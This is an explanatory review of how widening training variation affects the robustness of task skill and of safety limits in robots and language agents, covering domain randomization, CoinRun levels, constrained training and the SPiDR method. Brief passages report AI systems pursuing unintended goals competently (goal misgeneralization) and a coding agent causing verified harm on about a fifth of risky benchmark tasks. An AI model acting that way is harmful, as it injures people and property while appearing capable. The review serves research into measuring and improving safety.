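# How the breadth of training variation affects the robustness of safety and of capability

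## How breadth, skill and safety are defined and measured

In machine learning, the breadth of training variation is how much the situations a system meets in training differ in range, number and kind. Developers widen it deliberately, because a robot that has practised on many floors, or a language model that has seen requests worded in many ways, usually copes better with new ones. Safe behaviour, such as keeping to a speed limit or declining to help with a crime, also has to continue when the system moves from training to use. Whether breadth helps safety as much as it helps capability is an empirical question that is harder to test than it looks. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

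### A delivery robot and its floors

Engineers might train a robot to carry parcels through office buildings by using a simulator, where each practice run takes place on one simulated floor with its own corridors and slipperiness. The training distribution is the set of floors and how often each one comes up. The robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions such as turning left, slowing down or stopping. After each action the simulator gives a reward, such as plus one when a parcel reaches the right door and a small deduction for every second on the way. The total reward of a run is its return, and training adjusts the policy to make the average return as high as possible.

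A hospital then buys the robot. The hospital's corridors are wet in the mornings and full of people, some of them on crutches. Distribution shift is this difference between the situations in training and those in use. A situation is out-of-distribution if training included none of its kind. For example, encountering a person on crutches would be out-of-distribution if no simulated floor had anyone on crutches.

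In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that engineers cannot train on everything, because the world keeps producing situations that did not exist at training time. His example is a coffee-making robot that has only worked on an uncluttered surface and then encounters one with a vase on it. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three. The engineers can add vases to the simulator, but this resolves the ambiguity only for vases.

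Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the set-up formally. Everything that makes one floor different from another goes into a "context", which stays constant during a run. Training draws contexts from one set and testing from another. If R(π, C) is the average return of policy π over the contexts in C, the generalization gap is

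GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

A small gap between training and test scores is not enough to show robustness, because a policy that acts at random is likely to do equally badly on both and have a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the test score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. The same problem affects safety scores more severely.

### Three ways to widen training

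Suppose the engineers start with a fixed list of 50 floors that have no people on them and differ in layout and friction. They can expand the training in several ways, and they can increase each one without changing the others.

| Training set | Friction range | Distinct floors | Factors that vary | Practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6–0.8 | 50 | layout, friction | 1 million |
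| Wider range | 0.2–1.0 | 50 | layout, friction | 1 million |
| More floors | 0.6–0.8 | 5,000 | layout, friction | 1 million |
| More factors | 0.6–0.8 | 50 | layout, friction, lighting, crowding | 1 million |
| More practice | 0.6–0.8 | 50 | layout, friction | 10 million |

Widening the range of floors brings in slippery ones but spreads the same 50 floors more thinly. Raising the number of floors fills the original range more densely but still leaves out wet corridors. Domain randomization, in which the simulator draws physical or visual settings at random from chosen ranges, can widen the range, raise the number and vary more factors at the same time. More practice on the same floors adds data but no breadth. For that reason, Kirk and colleagues expect extra samples to help only up to a point, whereas even a little added variety can improve performance.

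The same split applies to language models. The number is the count of distinct prompts, a range might be the length of a conversation, and the factors include language, format and available tools. Ten thousand English paraphrases of one dangerous request provide many prompts but cover only one language.

Counting the factors that vary in training misses whether they vary together. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains in some worlds where friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 and gravity stays at 1, and in others where gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 and friction stays at 1. The agent never meets low friction and low gravity in the same world, so it has no chance to learn that they vary independently. Similarly, a delivery robot that has practised on slippery empty floors and dry crowded ones has no experience of the combination when it reaches the hospital, where floors are both slippery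 and crowded.

The number of environments can also overstate how varied training is. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate three things that developers of language agents tend to lump together: more recorded runs, more tasks under the same rules, and more environments with different rules. They define two environments as different only if some way of acting in them would produce a different record of observations, actions and feedback, so five thousand environments that look and respond alike count as one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, assembled 200 image-based environments for agents and identified 72 core abilities by breaking recorded runs into small, reusable parts. A well-chosen 30 of the 200 environments covered all 72 abilities. With total computing fixed, adding environment types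 did not steadily raise performance, and at some sizes performance fell. However, adding types on a fixed budget also reduced practice on each, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

Safety depends heavily on which factor varies. On empty floors, a policy that delivers parcels without hitting anyone and a policy that just delivers parcels behave identically, so reward cannot favour the careful one. Crowding creates distinguishing situations, in which pursuing the intended goal and a substitute lead to different behaviour. If the engineers had varied wall colour instead, the number of factors would have been the same, but the robot would have learned nothing about people. So there are three separate facts to record about any training set: how much data it holds, how varied the data are, and whether they include situations where safe and unsafe policies behave differently.

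### Two scores and four outcomes

Researchers score capability, the ability to carry out a task, by reward, accuracy or completion. Safety behaviour needs a separate score, which in reinforcement learning is usually a cost that the simulator reports alongside the reward. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, assigns costs for running into hazards, exceeding a speed limit, rising too high, touching the ground with a restricted limb and leaving the permitted area. Training allows the policy a safety budget, the largest expected cost it may incur, which experimenters can adjust.

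*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports results that show why return and cost need to be measured separately. On one simulated task with a cost limit of 25, the training algorithm CPO produced an average return of 35.5 at a cost of 13.2. Another algorithm, SAC-Lag, reached a return of 57.5 at a cost of 182.4. Judged by return alone, SAC-Lag would look better, even though its cost was more than seven times the limit.

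Back in the hospital, the two scores allow four outcomes that matter here. The robot may deliver on time and hurt nobody, so that both hold. It may lose its way, try the wrong doors and come back with its parcels, having given way to everyone it met: skill has failed harmlessly. It may find every ward promptly and clip patients on the way, which is skill holding while safety fails. Or it may sit by its charger all day with a perfect collision record, safe only because it does little. (It can of course also be lost and dangerous at once.)

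The lost robot and the idle robot both make few deliveries and cause no injuries, but only the lost one has shown any care around people. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in agents that operate smartphones. They took 700 risky moments from real use of more than 130 apps and classified each agent's next action as safe, unsafe or useless. For example, if a user asks for a song and the screen shows a paid subscription, asking the user first is safe, tapping "subscribe" is unsafe, and tapping somewhere irrelevant is useless. One agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time, but it took the safe action only 19.0% of the time and did nothing relevant in the other 71.5%. The researchers then reran some of the agents on a subset of cases with the screenshots removed. This made the agents look safer, because their unsafe actions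 fell on average from 13.0% to 4.1%, but their useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

As a remedy, Tang and colleagues divide the number of safe actions by the total of safe and unsafe ones, leaving out useless actions. AutoGLM 9B scores 66.7% on this measure. Safety results for simulated robots call for the same suspicion. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* warns that an agent that learns to end its runs early also records a low cost.

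### Benign and malign failure

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished benign from malign generalization failures, a distinction that much of the later literature uses. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure as benign when the agent fails to behave capably in a new situation, and malign when it behaves capably in pursuit of an unintended objective. The standard malign case is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. A benign failure can still cause harm, for example when a robot that cannot handle wet floors skids into a hospital bed.

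The short note *2-D Robustness* represents this with two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment. More robust capabilities are not always better. If the robot's goal has gone wrong, its owners may well prefer that it get confused in the hospital. The note also acknowledges that it is not obvious how to ground the two axes in measurable quantities.

Scores for task success and harm are a partial substitute, and they do not map neatly onto Christiano's terms. A robot that delivers on time but bumps into patients may have learned that only speed counts, or it may have learned to avoid people but misjudges its braking distance on wet floors. It would get the same two scores in either case. Plaut accepts that trying to be safe and failing differs from not trying, but prefers to define the problem by behaviour because nobody can observe an agent's "true internal goal" directly. That seems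 the right place to start when comparing robustness, provided no one infers a robot's motive from its collision count.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

The units used for reward and cost do not support statements such as "skill fell by 10% and safety by 50%" under some shift. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rescales reward so that 0 is the lowest return observed on a task and 100 the highest, and divides cost by the permitted threshold. Suppose a hospital robot's reward drops from 90 to 80 and its cost rises from 0.5 to 1.0. Its reward has fallen by a ninth, and its cost has doubled but is still just within the limit. Neither scale defines how large a drop in reward is equivalent to a given rise in cost. If the hospital halves the permitted threshold, every cost figure also doubles, even though the robot's behavior is the same.

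A second problem is that base rates affect safety scores. If the robot bumps into one in every 500 people it passes, and the hospital has ten times as many people per corridor as the office, collisions per delivery rise tenfold under the same policy. Base rates can also inflate a system's score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents at work and labels them safe or unsafe. R-Judge's main measure is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records caught. When a fraction p of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2p/(1 + p). R-Judge has p = 0.527, so the program scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though all five can partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging the accuracy on safe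 records and the accuracy on unsafe records instead gives the program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Safety is also harder to measure because the harms people care about most are rare, while capability scores average over common events. If the robot completes nine deliveries in ten, 100 trial runs will estimate that rate to within about six percentage points. If it injures someone once in 1,000 runs, the same 100 trials have a 90% chance of showing no injuries, and the engineers would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. When a report finds that skill declined under shift but safety did not, the only reason may be that the test had too few trials to detect a decline in safety.

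### What a fair test needs

To test whether breadth protects safety as well as it protects capability, researchers need to compare models whose training deliberately differed in breadth. They have to score each model on both capability and safety under the same shift. Most published tests meet only some of these requirements.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of its 212 risky programming tasks with a harmless twin that has the trap removed, and scores a system's safety only on tasks whose twin it can complete. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Claude Code tool, passed 92.0% of the twins but caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks. Incompetence cannot explain its safe results on the other eligible tasks, because it could complete their twins. However, the benchmark compares finished products and does not vary the breadth of their training.

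Combining a capability score from one benchmark with a safety score from another is unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that three safety benchmarks rank the same 18 models differently. Across only seven models, two of the safety scores had seemed to trade off against each other, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

Test conditions also have to differ meaningfully from training conditions. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that the opening states hardly varied over 100,000 starts of popular control tasks such as CartPole and Hopper, so a new test run is often close to a training run. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) creates a clearer difference by training groups of three simulated robots, then testing with more robots and more obstacles, and it plots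 success and safety side by side. The paper's own method stayed safe as conditions became more crowded, while the rival methods did not. However, every model trained with the same number of robots, so the experiment cannot show how varying that number in training would have affected the results.

An older experiment comes closest to measuring how breadth affects both safety and capability. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on small grids, each with one goal square and one lava square. They changed the number of training grids while keeping training at one million episodes. On unseen grids, they recorded the percentage solved and, separately, the percentage that ended in lava, which they counted as a catastrophe; running out of time was an acceptable failure. Even after training on 1,000 grids,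 the standard agent still walked into lava on unseen ones. Adding a classifier that blocked dangerous-looking moves reduced the catastrophes, but with more than 100 training grids the agent then solved fewer grids than the standard one, possibly because the classifier was too cautious. Kenton and colleagues varied only the number of environments and drew the test grids from the same distribution as the training grids, so they did not test the range or factors of variation, or out-of-distribution dangers.

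## How wider variation makes task skills robust

Kenton and colleagues measured both safety and skill, but most research on breadth measures only skill. Much of it comes from robotics, where engineers train in simulation because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break. Simulators get friction, motor delays and camera images slightly wrong. These errors create a sim-to-real gap, because reinforcement learning often finds policies that work only because of them. In domain randomization, engineers train a policy in many simulators that are inaccurate in different ways, instead of trying to build a single accurate one.

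### The procedure

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers do not know how slippery the hospital's floors are or how worn the brakes will be. They can proceed as follows.

1. Choose the parameters to vary, such as floor friction, the robot's mass and the delay between a command and the motor's response, and set a range for each.
2. At the start of a practice run, draw a value for every parameter from its range. Together these values define one simulated world.
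3. Let the current policy act in that world, and record its observations, actions and rewards.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its average return.
5. Draw a new world and repeat until the average stops rising.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, write the objective as finding the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_{μ∼ρ} [ E_{τ∼p(τ|π,μ)} [ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ] ].

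Here μ is the list of parameter values, ρ is the distribution the engineers draw them from, τ is the record of one run, and r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t. The inner expectation averages over runs in one world, and the outer one averages over worlds. The policy does not receive μ as an input, so the robot must act without knowing parameters such as how slippery the floor is.

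### The first robots trained this way

An early success came in vision, where Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. All the task images came from a crude renderer, which put random colours, gradients and checker patterns on every surface, added up to ten irrelevant objects, and moved the lights and camera. On 480 real webcam images of eight shapes, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot arm using two of these networks picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts. Errors in simulation were 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the networks were still less accurate on real images.

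In the same experiments, Tobin and colleagues tested variety separately from volume by keeping the training set at 10,000 images and changing how many distinct combinations of textures and lighting it contained. Accuracy on real images fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 combinations. With 1,000 combinations, training on 10,000 images worked about as well as training on 1,000, so the extra images helped little without new textures.

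The kind of variation mattered too. Networks trained with random textures and lighting but without irrelevant objects could still locate an object on an otherwise empty table, with an average error of 1.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for the full method. When other objects were present, their error was 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method.

Peng and colleagues applied the idea to physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table, and they randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times its normal value), the puck's friction, sensor noise and the time between actions. They did little to match the simulator to the real arm. A policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 real trials. A simpler network without memory succeeded in 67% of 12 trials when trained with randomization and failed all ten when trained without it.

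They then held one factor at a time fixed during training. Success on the real robot fell from 89% to 64% without variation in the arm's mass, to 48% without variation in the puck's friction, to 29% with fixed timing, and to 25% without sensor noise. These figures come from 12 to 27 trials each, so the exact order is uncertain, but the larger drops are too big to be chance. The policy trained with all the variation still succeeded 91% of the time when the researchers stuck a packet of crisps under the puck, a change the simulator had never included.

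### Letting the ranges widen automatically

Engineers using this method still had to choose every range by hand. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated the choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their algorithm begins with a single simulated world based on measurements of the real robot. It then picks a parameter at random, sets it to one edge of its current range, draws the other parameters from their own ranges and runs the policy. After enough runs at that edge, it moves the edge outward by a fixed step if the average score is above an upper threshold, or inward if the average is below a lower one. The ranges therefore widen only when the policy performs well at their edges.

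To measure breadth, Akkaya and colleagues average the logarithm of the range widths over the d parameters:

(1/d) Σ_i log(high_i − low_i).

They first tested the method on turning a block in a robot hand to a series of target orientations, with a maximum of 50 successes per trial. They trained one policy on manually chosen ranges and another on automatically widened ones, for almost 14 days each and with the same settings. The automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average. In simulation, the policy trained on manual ranges did slightly better, with 42.5 successes against 40.5. Over ten trials on the real hand, the policy trained on wider ranges averaged 13.3 successes per trial, compared with 2.7 for the other.

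Their best policy reached 32.0 successes with still wider ranges, but it also trained for longer and on more computers, so the gain can't be attributed to breadth alone. The same caveat applies to their best-known result, the Rubik's cube. A policy that had trained for months completed a full test scramble of 43 moves in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six, using a special cube that reported the angles of its own faces. With cameras alone, it never completed the full scramble.

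Widening the ranges gradually also made learning faster. When the researchers trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges, the wider ranges took longer to learn, and all of these policies improved more slowly than the one whose ranges grew during training.

### Present practice

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, trained one such model only on simulated demonstrations of five tasks, such as stacking bowls and pressing a bell, and varied different factors in the simulator. They then tested it in more than 10,000 real trials. The table shows real-world success rates averaged over the five tasks.

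| What varied in simulation | Average real-world success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Each row used 100 demonstrations per task, so the improvement came from variety, not from more data. Changes in geometry helped more than changes in appearance, probably because they force the model to connect what it sees with where it has to move. Even with all five factors varied, the model succeeded in hitting a block with a hammer only 11.5% of the time.

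Reinforcement learning can make a policy more robust even without randomization. Jin and colleagues also further trained a version of the model that had learned from unvaried demonstrations, using reinforcement learning in the same unvaried simulator. Its average real-world success rate rose from 5.6% to 33.4%. Adding randomization to the reinforcement learning raised it to 42.8%.

Other recent results are harder to attribute to breadth. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot succeeded in 69% of trials in new configurations after training on broad simulated data, against 23% after training on real demonstrations, but the simulated set was also eight times as large. *AffordSim* (2026) includes a cleaner but very small comparison. With 300 demonstrations in each case, varying the object's position within a 10 cm window raised the best model's success at picking up a banana from one in ten trials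 to three in ten. Success rose to five in ten with a 20 cm window but was four in ten with a 30 cm one, even though the wider windows came with more demonstrations.

Extra variety does not always help. *MESA* (2026) added demonstrations of 736 extra tasks to the training of two robot models while keeping total compute fixed, and found no consistent improvement on its tests of generalization. The extra tasks used the same verbs as the original ones with different objects, so they may not have added the kinds of variation that the tests used. They also reduced the training on each original task, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

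### How many game levels are enough

Video games make it easier to count environments, because a program can generate as many levels as researchers want. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin. They trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so only the number of levels changed.

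| Training levels | Simple network, unseen levels | Deeper network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 97.7% |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 98.3% | 98.1% |

After training on 100 levels, the deeper network solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new levels. Its performance on new levels flattened after about 4,000 training levels, because by then it had little room to improve. The simple network was still improving at 16,000. The number of training environments needed therefore depends on the network, and it also depends on the game. On randomly generated mazes, the deeper network (with memory added) solved 68.1% of unseen mazes after training on 1,000 and needed about 64,000 to reach 97.7%.

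*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels that includes CoinRun. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, beyond a certain point, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels. The researchers attribute this to easier levels teaching skills that help with harder ones.

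They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to finish one level to reach the next. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the order became random.

In the main experiments on both benchmarks, the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. These curves therefore show how well agents generalize within their training distribution, and give little evidence about how they would perform outside it. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent could score high either by pursuing the coin or by running to the right.

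### Why it can work, and why memory helps

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, give a mathematical account. They treat the simulator as a set of M possible worlds, one of which is the real one. Training finds the policy with the best average return over the set, and nobody tells the policy which world it is in. If V\*(real) is the best return that any policy could get in the real world and V^π(real) is what policy π gets there, the sim-to-real gap is

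Gap(π) = V\*(real) − V^π(real).

For a task of H steps, the worst possible gap is proportional to H, which would mean losing a fixed amount of reward at every step. Chen and colleagues prove that for the policy with the best average,

Gap = O( D √(M³ H log(MH)) ).

D is an upper limit on the average time the agent needs to get from any state to any other by the best route. The bound on the gap grows roughly with the square root of the task length H, so making a task 100 times as long raises the bound only about tenfold, ignoring the logarithm, and the loss per step shrinks. There is also a proof that every policy has a gap of order √(DMH) in at least one such set of worlds, so the bound's dependence on H is about as good as it can be.

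The central step of the proof assumes that some policy has a gap of at most C in each of the M worlds. The policy with the best average return must then have an average gap of at most C, so its gaps add up to at most MC. Because no gap can be negative, its gap in the real world is also at most MC. The remaining step is to construct a policy that does reasonably well in every world, and this construction uses memory.

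A delivery robot may be on a dry floor or a wet one, and its sensors show the same corridor in both cases. Without memory, it has to use the same braking force on both floors and will be wrong on at least one of them every time it stops. With memory, it can brake once, register how far it slid and adjust, so the mistake affects only a few steps instead of recurring throughout the task. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in the effect of at least one action, the policy can use those actions to work out which world it is in, and the gap then grows only with powers of log H.

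Experiments support this account. On a real robot arm, Peng and colleagues' policy with memory outperformed their policy without it, though the two networks also differed in other ways. Akkaya and colleagues looked for the mechanism directly by running their Rubik's cube policy through 10,000 simulated trials. Its first turn of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. When they erased its memory partway through a trial, the policy slowed down and then recovered. They also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of a trial and more than 80% correct later, although nobody had trained the policy to store the cube's size.

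The theorem assumes that the real world is in the set of training worlds and that training finds the best policy, and neither is certain in practice. Real simulators also have infinitely many settings, since friction can take any value in a range. In that case, the bound holds only if worlds close to the real one produce similar returns, and it weakens as the share of training worlds close to the real one falls. Widening the ranges is therefore useful if it brings the real world into the set, but widening them further weakens the guarantee, and a policy may start to hedge.

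The limit D is the most important condition for safety. It requires that the robot can always get from any state to any other. A robot that can fall down a stairwell and break violates this condition, and Chen and colleagues show that without it the gap can be as bad as the worst case. The theorem also covers only reward, so it doesn't limit how many people the robot may hit while it learns how slippery the floor is, unless the engineers include those collisions in the reward.

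### Variety in language-model training

Language models show a similar pattern when they learn to use tools such as search engines and databases. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built training tasks from 373 real tools for general use, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. Each task had its own random selection of 15 to 50 tools. To make sure every task had a solution, a model first ran the tools and then wrote a question that their results could answer.

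Researchers compared varied training with training on research tasks that always used the same search and browsing tools, matching the amount of data and training. The narrow training produced strong results on similar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks and tools it helped little and sometimes made the model worse. The varied training helped much more on those. When the researchers increased variety and volume separately, increasing variety gave better results on unfamiliar tasks, even with a quarter of the data.

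The benefit varies widely between experiments. When *Forge* (2026) trained a model on ten types of optimization problem instead of three, with less than a third as much data per type, the average score on unfamiliar benchmarks rose only from 53.0 to 53.6. Training time may explain some of this difference. In controlled experiments with artificial text, *Facts in Stats* (2025) found that high variety gave the best results only when training was long enough, and that medium variety worked best when training was short.

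Varying the instructions can also change what a model learns. If every training example has the same instructions, a model can score well by memorizing what to do and ignoring the instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) varied the instructions for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and for a card game. The models then succeeded substantially more often on new versions of the instructions in both games, because ignoring the instructions no longer worked during training.

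## Why randomized simulation can preserve skill and still break safety limits

Most of the robots and agents described so far learned from reward alone, so nothing in their training limited how they earned it. Engineers who want a limit can use constrained training, which searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a safety limit.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, combine this problem with domain randomization. Let μ again be the parameter values of one simulated world and ρ the distribution they come from. If J(π, μ) and C(π, μ) are the expected reward and expected cost of policy π in that world, and d is the safety budget, the problem is to

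maximize E_{μ∼ρ}[ J(π, μ) ] subject to E_{μ∼ρ}[ C(π, μ) ] ≤ d.

Both expectations are averages over many worlds, but the robot will work in only one.

### How an average hides a dangerous floor

Suppose the delivery robot trains on ten simulated floors and must average no more than 0.10 collisions with people per delivery. A policy averages 0.02 collisions on the nine dry floors and 0.70 on the one wet floor. Its mean across all ten is (9 × 0.02 + 0.70) / 10 = 0.088, which meets the limit. In a hospital whose corridors behave like the wet floor, the robot would hit people seven times as often as the limit allows.

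Adding floors can make this worse. With ten more dry floors, the mean falls to 0.054, although the robot is no safer on the wet one. The robot could now average up to 1.62 collisions per delivery on the wet floor and stay within the budget, compared with 0.82 before. A larger and more varied set of floors gives no protection if it shrinks the dangerous floor's share of the average.

Averaging hides poor rewards too, but usually with milder consequences. A robot that takes twice as long on the wet floor still delivers its parcels, whereas exceeding a safety limit even slightly is a violation. Training also pushes reward as high as it can, and lets the policy go right up to the safety limit whenever more risk brings more reward. A trained policy therefore tends to have little safety margin, and a small change in conditions can take it over the limit.

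Engineers could instead require the policy to meet the budget in every simulated world. Such methods are theoretically sound but hard to scale, according to As and colleagues. One difficulty is that the worst world for reward and the worst world for safety can differ. For example, thick carpet might slow the robot most, while a wet floor might make it most dangerous.

### When every simulator makes the same mistake

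Enforcing a safety limit on every simulated floor still does not guarantee that it will hold on a real floor that differs from all of them. In a small example from As and colleagues, the simulators are all identical, so averaging over them does not contribute to the failure.

In the delivery robot version of the example, the robot chooses between a main route and a side route. Either route can lead to a busy ward, where every step brings one unit of reward and one unit of cost, or to an empty ward with neither. In every simulator, the main route leads to the busy ward 55% of the time and the side route 50%. In the real building, the chances are 60% and 55%. The safety budget allows a 55% chance of reaching the busy ward. The robot learns to take the main route because, in simulation, it earns more reward and just meets the budget. In the real building, the main route exceeds the budget and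 only the side route meets it.

The simulators were wrong by five percentage points, but As and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur however small the error. The robot also earns more reward in the real building than in simulation, so anyone who judged the transfer by reward alone would think it had gone better than expected.

To find out how large the extra cost can be, As and colleagues compare the simulated and real worlds one step at a time. Let W(μ, real; s, a) be the distance between where world μ predicts the robot will be after taking action a in state s and where it will really be. (If the outcome is random, W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one set of outcomes must shift to match the other.) Let L be the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states, and let γ, a number just below 1, be the factor that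 makes later costs count less. Then

C(π, real) ≤ E_{μ∼ρ}[ C(π, μ) ] + (γL / (1 − γ)) · E_{μ∼ρ} E_{(s,a)}[ W(μ, real; s, a) ].

The last expectation averages over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. Each wrong prediction puts the robot in a slightly different state, which changes its future cost by at most L times the distance. Adding up these changes over the whole run gives the factor γ/(1 − γ).

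Small simulator errors can add up, because the bound multiplies them by a factor that is 99 when γ = 0.99. If L is 2 units of cost per metre and the simulators are wrong by 1 cm per step on average, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by at most 99 × 2 × 0.01 = 1.98. A policy with a simulated cost of 22 would then stay within a budget of 25. If the average error is 3 cm, the possible excess rises to 5.94. The real cost could then be as high as 27.94 under the bound, which no longer guarantees that the policy stays within the budget.

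### The penalty in SPiDR

The bound suggests penalizing the policy during training for visiting states where the simulators may be wrong. Nobody can compute the exact penalty, because W and L depend on the real world. SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", instead bases the penalty on disagreement among the simulated worlds.

For each state s and action a, the algorithm asks n simulated worlds for the next state and adds up the variances of their answers over the components of the state, such as position and speed:

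v(s, a) = Σ_j Var(s′_{1,j}, …, s′_{n,j}).

Training then uses the cost c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the delivery robot brakes from high speed, and one simulated world predicts that it will be 0.9 m further along while another predicts 1.1 m. The variance is 0.01, so with λ = 10 the penalty is 0.1. If the robot brakes from low speed and the predictions are 0.99 m and 1.01 m, the penalty is 0.001. The policy can therefore reduce its penalized cost by approaching people slowly, even if the robot has never hit anyone.

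The algorithm adds three steps to ordinary domain randomization.

1. For each training world, draw n companion worlds from the same ranges.
2. After every action, give the same state and action to the companion worlds, and compute v from their predictions.
3. Add λ·v to the recorded cost, and continue from the training world's own next state.

Any standard algorithm for constrained problems can then raise average reward while keeping average penalized cost within the budget. Eight companion worlds were enough to keep costs within budget in three simulated walking tasks, and using up to 32 made training only slightly longer.

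As and colleagues prove that a policy trained with the exact penalty stays within the safety budget in the real world. The proof follows almost directly from the bound, since the penalized cost in simulation is at least as high as the real cost. It assumes that some policy can meet the penalized budget, that the simulators' errors are finite, and that expected future cost changes smoothly from state to state. The last assumption is hard to meet for a robot at the top of a staircase, where a few centimetres can separate a safe run from a fall.

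Replacing the exact penalty with disagreement requires further assumptions. The real world must behave similarly to the average of the simulated worlds, and the ranges must not be too wide. The set of possible states must be bounded, and the predicted next states must always vary by some minimum amount. Under these conditions, for any given state and action and with probability at least 1 − α,

max_μ W(μ, real; s, a) ≤ C₁·v(s, a) + C₂·ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

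Here ε is an upper bound on how far the real world, and each simulated world, can be from the average simulator. The C terms depend on the problem, the chosen α and, weakly, on n. Adding companion worlds shrinks the last two terms but doesn't change ε. In the two-ward example, the simulators are identical, so comparing them cannot reveal the error they share. Under the minimum-variation assumption, a large enough λ can still cover such an error, but the engineers have to know how large λ must be.

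### Trials on a race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues tested the method on two real robots, with all training done in simulation. A remote-controlled car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. Its cost for touching an obstacle was its kinetic energy on contact, so a hard crash counted more than a gentle bump. A Unitree Go1, a dog-sized, four-legged robot, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of one at every step in which any joint came too close to the end of its range, because extreme movements can make the legs strike each other and cause a fall or damage.

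The SPiDR study trained five policies with different random seeds for each method, and tested each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. On both robots, plain domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the hardware. SPiDR stayed within the limit on both robots. The Go1 result also held with a different training algorithm.

Skill outlasted safety on the Go1 but not on the car. On the Go1, plain randomization broke the joint limit, but it lost about as much reward as SPiDR did in the move from simulation to hardware. On the car, plain randomization also did worse at the task than SPiDR. Its policies drove too fast and often overshot the target, which reduced both skill and safety, whereas SPiDR's slower policies stopped in time.

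The Go1's safety limit also concerns a mild form of harm. A joint can enter the outer part of its range without hitting anything, so breaking this limit indicates a higher risk of damage, not an accident.

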